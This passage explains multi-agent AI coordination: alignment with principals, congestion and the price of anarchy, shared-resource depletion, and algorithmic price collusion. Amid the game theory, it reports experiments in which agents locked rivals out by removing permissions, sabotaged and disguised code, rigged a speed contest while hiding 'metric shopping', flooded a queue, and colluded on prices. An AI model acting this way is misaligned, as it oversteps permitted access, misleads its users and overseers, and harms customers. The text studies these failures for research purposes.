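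The correction R matters because perfect alignment and capability do not quite guarantee the best total for the principals. Suppose a hospital's agent and a cinema's agent must decide which building gets the last hour of electricity. The hour is worth 50 to the hospital and 6 to the cinema, but the hospital's agent scores it as 5 and the cinema's agent as 6. Each agent still wants exactly what its principal wants, because the hospital's agent only uses a different scale. But if the agents cooperate to maximise the sum of their scores, the cinema gets the electricity.

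That outcome is still Pareto-optimal, meaning nobody can gain without someone else losing. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and capable agents always achieve at least Pareto optimality. Such agents are also guaranteed to reach the highest total payoff only if the ratio between the principal's and the agent's payoffs is the same for every principal-agent pair.

Collective alignment sets a different limit, which holds however well the agents cooperate. Each car would most like to have the motorway to itself, so the ideal average is 6. Both cars cannot be alone on the same road, and the best attainable average is 4. In general, the gap between the ideal and the best attainable average is at most (K/n) × Σ mᵢ × (1 − collective alignment). For the cars, K is 1 and this bound is 2, which equals the actual gap.

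Sourbut and colleagues describe success on all four measures as necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. That is too strong unless they mean guaranteed good outcomes, and even then the payoff scales have to match. For example, if both agents at the booking server aimed to maximise the principals' total payoff, both would hold back and the principals would get the best result, even though neither agent would be perfectly aligned with its own principal.

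### Tests on random games

Sourbut and colleagues tested the theory on computer-generated games with about ten possible outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time, kept the others at 0.9, and generated 25 games at each step. The principals' average payoff rose as each measure increased. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because agents can coordinate fairly easily with so few outcomes.

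The same pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes and with the other measures fixed at values from 0 to 1, although the theoretical limit was looser in larger games. In another 100,000 simulated outcomes, mismatched payoff scales could leave the principals with some regret even when the agents were perfectly aligned and had none.

These games were random tables of numbers, and no AI model played them, so the results illustrate the mathematics but don't show how often real agents leave all their principals worse off.

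Measuring real agents would also be hard. In a test on 100 random games with up to 10,000 outcomes, estimates of alignment from limited observations were much more accurate than estimates of capability. An observer can estimate alignment by comparing the agents' payoffs in whatever outcomes occur, but estimating capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved, which their actions may never reveal. The observer also has to see them act both separately and together, because skill at one does not imply skill at the other.

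### What the model leaves out

In the model, every principal has exactly one agent of its own, so it does not cover the three clinics that share a scanner agent, the doctor who runs several agents, or agents that hire one another. It also assumes full delegation, so a buyer cannot step in halfway through a negotiation to lower the spending limit.

Adding payoffs together requires a common scale for different people's gains and losses, and one passenger's delay may not matter as much as another's. One can avoid this problem by counting a change as an improvement only if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. But this test cannot rank payoffs of 6 and 2 against payoffs of 3 and 3, which is the choice the cars face on a single trip.

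Principals may also misstate their wishes on purpose. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) analyses the game in which principals choose what to tell their agents. It distinguishes the gain an agent could have made by playing any other strategy from the gain its principal could have made by giving it a different instruction. Only the second gain, called within-range regret, gives the principal a reason to lie. Across 60,000 random games, within-range regret was smaller than the first gain in 58% of cases and averaged 1.17, compared with 1.64 for the first.

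In an auction, whether owners can safely tell their agents what an item is really worth to them depends on how the agents are designed. If an agent bids whatever value its owner reports, telling the truth is safe in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the agents instead learn from past rounds which bids would have done best, telling the truth is safe in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid. An owner who did not know how the agents worked could easily make the wrong choice about whether to report truthfully.

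Real agents may pursue more than the payoffs they are given. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents built on language models took other agents' payoffs into account when they had the option to cooperate. Agents in symmetrical positions tended towards maximising their combined payoff, while those in very different positions settled on other compromises.

Considerate agents might escape the trap in Lemma 2, but each principal has a reason to replace its own with a selfish one. Against a considerate agent at the booking server, a selfish agent earns 3, where another considerate agent would earn 2. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that competitive pressure may drive deployed systems towards aggressive equilibria.

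### Miscoordination and conflict

Whether better agents would help depends on whether the group is failing because agents with a shared goal miscoordinate or because agents with different goals conflict. Hammond and colleagues count a goal as shared only if the agents have the same or nearly the same preferences over outcomes, so two agents that each want to win the same prize do not share a goal.

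One experiment used two versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. One was trained on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on the Indian practice of pulling over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both practices are meant to let the vehicle through, and either would have worked if all the drivers had followed it.

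Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. They are less optimistic about conflict, because more capable agents may also be better at pursuing selfish aims. They count an outcome as conflict if the agents' goals partly overlap and some other outcome would make at least one agent better off and none worse off.

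By this definition, two cars on a congested motorway are not in conflict if they will make only one trip, because taking different routes would leave one of them worse off. They are in conflict if they can take turns using the motorway over several trips, because both would gain. The welfare regret per trip is 1 in both cases, so regret and conflict are different.

An agreement can turn one problem into the other. Suppose that whenever the cars split up, the one on the motorway has to pay the other 2. Each then ends up with 4. If car 2 takes the motorway, car 1 now prefers the beachfront, where it gets 4 instead of 3. If car 2 takes the beachfront, car 1 still prefers the motorway, where it gets 4 instead of 0. Splitting up is now an equilibrium, and the cars only have to decide which of them takes which road. If both choose the beachfront hoping to be paid, they get nothing, but a simple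 signal would now be enough to prevent this.

### Three agents and one server

Anthropic's experiment with three agents rewriting the same program in three different languages is a more realistic case of conflicting goals. The company based it on behaviour it had seen in real use. It ran 120 episodes for each model and sorted them by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out, for instance by removing their permissions.
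- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents refused to continue.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
- **Unsettled:** the dispute was still going on when time ran out.

Of the Mythos 5 episodes, 98% ended in a truce and about 2% ended in one of the other three ways. According to the software blog Hyrax, 61% of episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and 60% with Opus 4.6 ended by force. Dozens of other episodes with those two older models never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours.

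During the sabotage, some agents disguised their programs as another agent's. In the more successful episodes, the agents eventually recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not being hostile. Many then removed the harmful code, left written apologies and asked for a human to step in.

In some runs that ended in a truce, a Mythos agent first locked the others out and only later reversed this. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can use force more quickly. This partly supports Hammond and colleagues' worry, although Mythos 5 also had by far the best record of reaching a truce. All three agents in each episode were copies of the same model, so the results may not carry over to disputes between different companies' agents.

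The experiment only partly illustrates Lemma 2, because the agents were probably not perfectly aligned with their users. Someone who asks for a program in Rust is unlikely to want the agent to disable colleagues' accounts. Anthropic compares such a request to one for new shoes, which has unstated limits on size and price. Agents that respected such limits would have done less damage, but they would still have had to resolve a conflict, because the program could end up in only one language.

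Some truces came at a user's expense. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and its reasoning included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost and gave up on their users' instructions.

This was surely better than four hours of sabotage, and a human manager might also have chosen the fastest program. But nobody had asked the users whether speed should decide, or whether they agreed to a contest. As with the hospital and the cinema, agents can cooperate successfully and still give the principals' wishes the wrong weight. Handing the decision to a human avoids this if someone with authority over all three projects is available.

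### Teams that share a goal

Some difficulties remain even when agents' goals do not conflict. Anthropic also asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team shared a forum and a code repository for 12 hours. The agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a team can merge into the main version.

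In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few of them. Their changes often clashed, and the agents then abandoned them. The share they merged fell steeply as the teams grew.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a fair amount of shared code. Anthropic measured shared code as the proportion of an agent's files that other agents had written.

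Central direction did not solve the problem. Some teams had instructions to form groups with particular roles, such as programmers, artists and play testers. Others had to take assignments from one agent acting as chief executive. Neither arrangement made much difference compared with telling the agents to work together.

All the games were poor, with confusing interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players. Anthropic attributes this to the models' bad taste in game design, so the games' quality is weak evidence about coordination. The abandoned pull requests are better evidence, because they show agents with a common goal obstructing each other's work.

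A team of agents can also coordinate well enough to finish the job but neglect other things its principal cares about. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and a software company. The teams were better at meeting business goals but worse at following the ethical standards set for the models. Agents working on narrow parts of a task tended to drop constraints that applied to the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

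These experiments do not prove that aligned agents can form a misaligned group because, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out, they do not establish that each agent was perfectly aligned to begin with. Some of the failures may come from weaknesses that the individual agents already had and that teamwork exposed. Lemma 2 avoids this problem by assuming perfect alignment, but it applies to agents whose interests differ. For a team with a single goal, the more modest practical lesson from Shen and colleagues is that the whole team should be tested, because good results from its members on their own are not enough.

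## Congestion and the exhaustion of shared resources

Agents can make one another worse off just by using the same road, server or fishing ground, even if they never communicate or know about one another. If they only crowd the resource, the harm stops when some of them leave, but if they use it up, it may never recover. The theory of crowding is more complete than the theory of depletion, and for some networks mathematicians have proved exactly how much worse outcomes can be without global coordination.

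### Two roads and a thousand drivers

The economist Arthur Pigou described the basic problem in 1920. Suppose 1,000 drivers can choose between two roads from one town to another. The wide road always takes 1 minute, and the narrow road takes x/1,000 minutes when x drivers use it. Even with all 1,000 drivers on it, the narrow road is no slower than the wide one, so a driver who only wants to arrive soon has no reason to take the wide road. If everyone takes the narrow road, each trip lasts 1 minute and the drivers spend 1,000 minutes in total.

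With 500 drivers on each road, those on the wide road would still need 1 minute, but those on the narrow road would need only half a minute. The total would be 500 + 250 = 750 minutes, the lowest possible. Half the drivers would be faster than before, and none would be slower. But anyone on the wide road could save almost half a minute by moving to the narrow one, so drivers would keep moving until the narrow road was no longer faster.

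The drivers ignore an externality. Someone who joins the narrow road delays every driver already on it by a thousandth of a minute. If there are 900 of them, the newcomer saves about 0.1 minutes and adds a total of 0.9 minutes to the others' trips.

The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest attainable total cost. Here it is 1,000/750, or 4/3. A ratio of 1 would mean that letting drivers choose for themselves does not raise the total cost.

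In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess found that a new road can slow everyone down. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) presents a simple version with two routes from start to finish, each made up of a narrow road and a wide road. The travel time on a narrow road equals the fraction of all travellers who use it, while the travel time on a wide road is always 1. The narrow road comes first on the upper route and last on the lower route. Half of the travellers take each route, so everyone's travel time is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

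Now someone builds a link that takes no time to cross, from the end of the upper route's narrow road to the start of the lower route's narrow road. The first traveller to use the link takes both narrow roads, for a travel time of about 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Others follow, and the narrow roads fill up until everyone uses the link. Each narrow road then takes 1, and each trip takes 2. Going back to an old route would also take 2, for one narrow road and one wide one, so nobody gains by switching. The link has raised everyone's travel time from 1.5 to 2, and they would all be better off if it closed.

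This may have happened on real roads. For example, traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed an elevated expressway. For AI agents, the link could be a convenient new tool that sends every request through the same two databases.

### A limit on the loss

The price of anarchy in Braess's network is 2/1.5, or 4/3 again. It cannot exceed 4/3 in any network where each road's travel time rises linearly with its traffic and each user is too small to affect the traffic alone. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses give a short proof in *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*.

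For each road, let x be the traffic at equilibrium and y the traffic in the best arrangement. Each user of a road with traffic x pays ax + b, where a and b are not negative and may differ from road to road. Now imagine freezing every road's cost at its equilibrium level. At these costs everyone is already on a cheapest route, so moving people to the routes they would take in the best arrangement cannot lower the total. Adding up over all the roads gives the equilibrium inequality:

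Σ x(ax + b) ≤ Σ y(ax + b)

The left side is the total cost at equilibrium, which we can call E. The right side combines the best arrangement's traffic with the equilibrium's costs, so we split each of its terms in two:

y(ax + b) = y(ay + b) + ay(x − y)

The terms y(ay + b) add up to B, the total cost of the best arrangement. The product y(x − y) is largest when y is half of x, where it equals x²/4. Each leftover term is therefore at most ax²/4, which is at most a quarter of what that road's users pay at equilibrium. Together the leftover terms come to at most E/4, so:

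E ≤ B + E/4, and therefore E ≤ (4/3) × B

Pigou's two-road example reaches this limit exactly, because the best arrangement halves the traffic on the narrow road and travel time on the wide road does not depend on traffic.

The proof also shows why the ratio for real road networks is usually below 4/3. The leftover terms involve only ax, the part of the cost that comes from traffic, and most car journeys take a fair amount of time even on empty roads. If at least half of every road's equilibrium cost is the fixed part b, the leftover terms total at most E/8, and the limit falls to 8/7, or about 1.14. Correa and colleagues cite a study of several realistic road networks in which the highest ratio was 1.15.

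They also show that extra capacity can substitute for coordination. If each road's travel time rises in a straight line with its traffic, the total travel time of selfish users is no more than that of a perfectly coordinated group 25% larger on the same network. If travel time rises with the square of the traffic, the figure is about 38%. However steeply travel time rises, the coordinated group never needs to be more than twice as large for this to hold, as long as each road's travel time depends only on its own traffic.

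The limit of 4/3 does not apply when travel times rise steeply with traffic. Suppose the travel time on Pigou's narrow road is the fraction of drivers on it raised to the power of 10. The trip then takes almost no time until the road is nearly full. Selfish drivers still all take it, and each has a travel time of 1. The best arrangement keeps about 21% of them on the wide road and has an average travel time of about 0.28, so the price of anarchy is 3.5. Roughgarden shows that the price of anarchy grows without limit as the power increases. Servers are more like this road than Pigou's original, because waiting times in a queue stay short until demand approaches capacity and then rise sharply.

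### A small number of users

The equilibrium inequality assumes that one user's change of route does not affect the delay on any route. This does not hold for a company's agent that routes a large share of the traffic. Such an agent may keep its traffic on a slow route because moving it would congest the faster one.

Roughgarden gives an example with four users, whom we can picture as agents each sending one file between data centres U, V and W. A file takes no time to travel from V or W to U. On every other link, each file takes as many seconds as there are files on that link. One agent sends from U to V, one from U to W, one from V to W and one from W to V. If they all use direct links, each file takes 1 second, and the total is 4 seconds.

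Suppose instead that every agent sends its file by way of the third centre. The two files from U take 3 seconds each and the other two take 2 seconds each, for a total of 10 seconds. If the agent sending from U to V switched to the direct link, its file would be the third there and would still take 3 seconds. None of the other agents can gain by switching either, so this is an equilibrium, with a price of anarchy of 10/4, or 5/2. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, notes that 5/2 is the worst possible ratio for any finite number of equal-sized users with delays that rise in a straight line with load.

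The direct routes are also an equilibrium, so these agents have no conflict like the one on Pigou's roads. They would all be content with the direct routes, but no agent can move the group there by switching routes alone.

### Why the switching stops

In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal proved that users who take turns switching to better routes always end up at an equilibrium. His proof uses a number now called a potential function. Each road contributes its travel time with one user, plus its travel time with two users, and so on up to its current number of users, and the potential function is the total for all roads.

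On Pigou's roads, with x drivers on the narrow one, the potential is:

(1 + 2 + … + x)/1,000 + (1,000 − x)

When a driver leaves the wide road and becomes the 600th on the narrow one, the potential loses 1 and gains 0.6, a net fall of 0.4. The driver's travel time falls by the same amount, from 1 minute to 0.6. The two changes are equal for any switch in any such network, so every switch that helps the person making it also lowers the potential. Because there are only finitely many possible arrangements, the potential cannot keep falling forever. The switching stops at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain from another move.

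Selfish switching reliably minimises the potential rather than the total travel time. The potential leaves out the delay that each newcomer causes for the others, and a toll equal to that delay would correct the mismatch.

The guarantee can also fail if everyone reacts to the same traffic report at the same moment, because they may all rush to the empty road and then all rush back. The proof also doesn't cover users who send different amounts of traffic. Roughgarden describes a network with two users, one sending twice as much traffic as the other. If each must send all its traffic along a single route, the network has no equilibrium, because one of them can always do better by switching.

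Small departures from the fastest route can change total travel time by a much larger percentage. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) considers a journey over ten copies of Pigou's two roads in a row. At equilibrium everyone takes the narrow road every time, and the journey lasts 10 minutes. Suppose instead that each driver takes the wide road once, a tenth of them at each stage. Every narrow road then carries 90% of the drivers and takes 0.9 minutes, so the journey lasts 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 minutes. A driver who took only narrow roads would need 9 minutes. Everyone is within about 1% of the fastest route, yet the journey is 9% shorter than at equilibrium. A navigation app could use this to shorten journeys if its users did not mind taking routes a few seconds slower than the fastest. But on some networks an equally small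 departure from the fastest route makes the total about 10% worse.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

Real agents rarely know how travel time on every road depends on traffic. They have to learn it from experience, and the traffic changes as they learn because the other agents are learning too.

Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, put 100 simple learning programs on Braess's network for 100,000 rounds. Each program used Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. It stored an estimated cost for each of the three routes, took the one that looked cheapest 99% of the time, and picked at random otherwise. After each trip it updated the estimate for the route it had taken:

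new estimate = old estimate + α × (cost just paid − old estimate)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the program remembers only its latest trip.

With many settings, the programs never settled at the equilibrium. The average cost repeatedly dropped suddenly from near 2 towards the optimum of 1.5, then crept back up to 2. This happens because the programs' estimates go out of date. A program that leaves the crowded link keeps an estimate of about 2 for its cost. As others leave, the link's actual cost falls well below that, but the program does not update its estimate until it happens to try the link again. Meanwhile, the lighter traffic lowers costs for all the programs. The average cost over the whole run was lowest with learning rates of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. When Carissimo and colleagues let the programs learn just as quickly about routes they had not taken, the cycles disappeared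 and the programs reached the equilibrium.

So these agents sometimes did better than the theory predicts because they were badly informed, but that advantage is easily lost. Carissimo and colleagues also asked whether a designer would want to use the same learning rate as everyone else. When all the other programs had a rate of 0.6, one program did best with a rate of about 0.01. When the others learned slowly, a fast learner did better. No shared rate was stable. Designers choosing software now faced the dilemma that agents had faced in choosing routes, because if each designer chose the best rate for their own program, most or all of the gain over the equilibrium disappeared.

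Total travel time can also hide inequality between groups of agents. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, ran similar programs on a version of Braess's network in which 100 agents start from each of two places. When everyone learned at the same rate, total travel time settled between the optimum and the equilibrium, and neither group had a lasting advantage. When one group learned up to five times as fast as the other, total travel time was about the same, but the group that learned more slowly had longer journeys.

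They then modelled the Amsterdam metro, with commuters travelling to the central station from the west and the east. In theory, this network has no price of anarchy, and each new line makes it faster and fairer. At equilibrium, the total cost falls from 9,700 before the North–South line opened in 2018 to 7,349 with it, and to 6,648 with another that does not yet exist. The gap between the two groups' average costs falls from 27 to 4.5.

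Learning agents did not always achieve this. Michailidis and colleagues measure the "price of learning", the total cost at a given moment during learning divided by the lowest attainable cost. On the first two versions of the metro it eventually fell to 1, but this took thousands of rounds when learning rates were very unequal. On the third version it sometimes stayed above 1 permanently, and the faster learners kept their advantage.

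The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether learning fast is an advantage. In one, a slow learner gained from being among fast ones, while in the other the slow learners lost. The set-ups differ in several ways. For instance, Carissimo's programs explored at a constant rate, while those in the metro study explored less over time. Neither result supports a general rule that the fastest learner does best, but both suggest that principals with different software can get quite different results from the same network.

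### Language models on Braess's network

In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) gave a similar network to agents built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The researchers copied an earlier experiment with human volunteers, in which 18 players choose a route in each of 40 rounds. At equilibrium, without the link, which they call a bridge, nine players take each route and everyone loses 300 points, while with the bridge, all 18 use it and lose 360 each.

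A language model has no memory of earlier rounds unless its prompt includes them. The researchers tried eight ways of presenting them, which differed in three respects. The agent received either the full transcript of the game or a short summary. It learned either its payoff in each round or its regret, meaning how much more it would have earned on the best route. It saw either everyone's choices or only its own. The table gives the average number of players on the bridge for some of these versions and for three comparisons.

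| Players | Average number on the bridge, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o: full transcript, payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.74 |
| GPT-4o: summary, payoffs, everyone's choices | 10.88 |
| GPT-4o: full transcript, regret, own choices | 17.52 |
| GPT-4o: summary, regret, own choices | 17.71 |
| Two standard learning algorithms | 13.81 and 13.87 |
| Human volunteers | 14.82 |
| Equilibrium | 18 |

The model, the network and the instructions stayed the same, but changing the description of past rounds moved the result from far below the human average to almost exactly the equilibrium. A result from one version of the description is therefore not enough to conclude whether language models fall into Braess's trap.

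Playing closer to the equilibrium did not always raise the agents' payoffs. On the network without a bridge, summaries did raise them. Agents with the full transcript tended to react to the latest round and often crowded onto one route, so the quieter route carried only about 15% of them. With summaries, it carried about 40%, close to the ideal 50%. Agents lose an average of 340 points when 15 take one route and 3 take the other, compared with 304 when they split 11 and 7. On the network with a bridge, summaries generally lowered payoffs because they helped each agent see that the bridge was its best choice.

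A principal would still want its agent to have the clearest description, because the bridge is never a worse choice than either of the other routes, whatever the other players do. An agent that avoids the bridge out of confusion helps the group but hurts its own principal. The experiment used one model from 2024. Goodyear and colleagues left reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, for later research because of their cost.

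### A flooded queue

In 2026 Anthropic saw a more severe case of congestion when it asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

This has the same structure as the game between two agents at a booking server, but it happened in a real system and the result was far worse. The theory that assumes delay rises in a straight line with load would be a poor guide here, since the system was far beyond the point at which delays rise sharply.

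One run does not show how common such floods are, and we cannot calculate a price of anarchy without knowing how many jobs a coordinated group would have completed. Anthropic suggests that a central forum might help by letting the agents agree on a protocol, such as a minimum time between requests. It adds that success would depend on the agents' instructions and motives and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. An agreement alone does not remove the incentive to flood, so a server that ignores excess requests would be more reliable, but it needs an operator with the authority to set the limit.

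### A lake that can run out

The server works again when the flood of requests stops, but a fishery may not recover so easily. Suppose that five boats share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. After each month's fishing, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tonnes. If the boats take 10 tonnes each, 50 remain and the lake fills up again. They can go on like this indefinitely, and over 12 months each boat catches 120 tonnes.

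If each boat takes 2 tonnes more each month, or 12 instead of 10, the stock falls from 100 tonnes to 40 in the first month and recovers only to 80. The next month it falls to 20 and recovers to 40. In the third month the boats catch the last 40 tonnes and the lake is empty. Each boat has caught 32 tonnes, about a quarter of what it could have caught in a year at 10 tonnes a month.

Each boat has an incentive to overfish because it keeps its whole catch but bears only part of the damage. One more tonne caught today means 2 fewer tonnes in the lake next month. If the five boats share that loss equally, each loses 0.4 tonnes, so the boat that took the extra tonne gains 0.6 tonnes overall. A single owner of the lake would bear the whole 2-tonne loss and so would not catch the extra tonne.

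This calculation covers only one month. Over a longer period, crews can limit their catch on condition that the others do too, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented many communities that sustained shared resources with their own rules. But such restraint requires users to know how much fishing the lake can sustain, see what others take, and care about later months.

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested language models on this problem in a simulation called GovSim. In each run, five agents shared either a lake like the one above, a pasture, or a river that their factories polluted. They chose how much to take, saw what the others had taken, and could then discuss it. A run counted as a survival if the resource lasted 12 months. Nearly all of the 15 models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%.

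Many of the agents did not seem to work out how their catches would affect the lake in later months. They did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did. Agents overused the resource more when they could not talk to one another. These models are now old, so their survival rates are weak evidence of how current models would do. The more lasting finding is that the agents had separate weaknesses in forecasting and in reaching agreements.

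### Whether better reasoning helps

A model that reasons well should be able to calculate that the lake can spare 50 tonnes a month, which would correct the first weakness. It can also calculate that it would gain by taking more than its share. Experiments in 2025 showed that this second effect can be large.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested models in a public goods game. Each player has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a pool, which is doubled and divided equally among the players. With four players, a contribution of 100 returns only 50 to the contributor, but if all four contribute, each ends up with 200. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 only 20%. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents play repeatedly and punish one another. The o1 models again had trouble cooperating, while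 some models without extended reasoning cooperated consistently.

In a single round, keeping the points is the best choice for a player who cares only about its own score, just as the bridge is the best choice for a traveller, so o1 did not reason badly. GPT-4o's generosity was better for the group, but it may have reflected a habit from training rather than an understanding of the game. A model that only tends to share could still empty a lake if it misjudged how fast the fish breed.

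More recent work suggests that agents' goals matter at least as much as their ability. Willis and colleagues (2026) had language models write strategies for social dilemmas, then tested the strategies in populations of hundreds of agents. When the instructions put individual gain first, newer models tended to produce worse results for the whole population than older ones. In Anthropic's tests of a dispute over a shared server, however, the newest model reached a truce far more often than the older ones, even though its agents had incompatible instructions.

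These results are compatible if stronger reasoning makes an agent better at whatever its situation rewards. A selfish agent does best in a single round by contributing nothing. When a fishery has to last for years, an agent can do better by limiting its catch, provided that it expects the others to do the same and its principal has not told it to maximize its short-term catch.

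## Markets in which agents set the prices

Restraint among sellers can hurt customers, even though similar restraint would save a fishery. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. Software has set many prices for years, and language models are starting to do the same. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI determines some of its domestic fares.

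### Competition in a single round

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described the basic case in 1883. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them $10 a unit. A hundred buyers each want one unit, will pay up to $20, and go to the cheaper seller. If the prices are equal, each seller gets half the buyers.

If both charge $20, each makes a profit of 50 × $10 = $500. But a seller that charges $19.99 gets all 100 buyers and makes $999. The other would then do better at $19.98, and so on down to $10. At that price a seller that charges more loses all its buyers, and one that charges less loses money on every sale. The Nash equilibrium price therefore equals cost, even with only two sellers. (If prices move in whole cents, a cent or two above cost is also stable.)

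When the products differ a little, some buyers stay with the more expensive seller, and the equilibrium price is above cost. Most of the experiments below use such a market, with the numbers from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Each unit costs the seller $1, two sellers competing in a single round would charge $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge $1.92. Prices above the competitive price of $1.47 are a sign of possible collusion.

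### What repetition changes

Sellers usually compete again the next day, so each can make its future prices depend on what the other does now. The simplest such strategy, called the grim trigger, is to charge $20 until someone undercuts and then charge $10 forever. This threat is believable because once both sellers charge $10, neither can gain by changing its price.

Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor δ, the value a seller places today on a dollar of profit in the next round. A seller that keeps to $20 earns 500 + 500δ + 500δ² + …, which adds up to 500/(1 − δ). A seller that undercuts earns 999 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to $20 is at least as good if:

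500/(1 − δ) ≥ 999, or δ ≥ 499/999, which is just under 0.5

More generally, let C be a seller's profit per round while both keep the high price, D its profit in the round when it undercuts, and N its profit per round once the punishment starts. The seller has no reason to undercut if:

C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

In Calvano's market, profits per 100 potential customers are 33.8 at the monopoly price (C), 22.3 for N, and about 41.2 for a seller that undercuts. The threshold is therefore (41.2 − 33.8)/(41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.4. It rises with the number of sellers. If n sellers share Bertrand's market equally, each gives up more by not undercutting as n grows, and the threshold is about 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.88 for eight.

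Few firms are too impatient for this. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a seller that changes its price daily has a discount factor of about 0.9999. Detection is more likely to be the obstacle. Keppo and colleagues show that if a seller notices its rival's price cut only with probability ρ, the rival's threshold becomes:

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N))

In Bertrand's market, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion rises from 0.5 when a price cut is certain to be detected to 0.8 when the chance of detection is one in four. Software that reads every competitor's posted price within minutes brings that chance close to 1 and shortens the time in which a price cut is profitable.

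The formula shows when a high price can last, but not whether sellers will reach it. Charging $10 in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, however patient the sellers are. Finding out which equilibrium the pricing agents reach takes experiments.

### Learning programs and petrol stations

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method of the route-choosing programs on Braess's network, but let each program remember the previous round's prices. With 15 possible prices there were 225 combinations to remember, and a program could learn a different response to each. They measured the result as a profit gain:

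profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Two programs reached gains of 70–90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. In one typical setting, the gain was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

High prices could also mean that the programs had failed to discover that undercutting pays. To rule this out, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back to the old level, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. So the programs had learned a milder version of the grim trigger, in which the punishment is temporary. Programs with no memory of past prices,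 which cannot punish a rival's price cut, made only modest gains.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect in Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures shifted within four weeks, and about 20% of stations met the test.

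Stations that buy pricing software may differ from the rest in other ways that affect their profits. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's choice from how many stations of the same brand had adopted the software, since headquarters often help to pay for new technology. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarise the results in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher when every station had adopted than when none had. When only some had adopted, margins did not rise.

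Margins also did not rise at stations that adopted the software but had no local competitor. Software that only predicted demand better should have helped those stations too, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation for the increases elsewhere. Adopters also became quicker to cut their prices when a rival did. However, the researchers had to infer which stations had the software, and they could not tell whether rivals had bought it from the same supplier, which might have pooled their data.

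### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices in Calvano's market for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent received up to 100 rounds of price history, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The agents could not exchange messages.

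The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. One added that the agent should not take actions that "undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and stated that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level of $1.47. Prices averaged $1.69 with the second version and were much higher with the first, sometimes exceeding the monopoly level.

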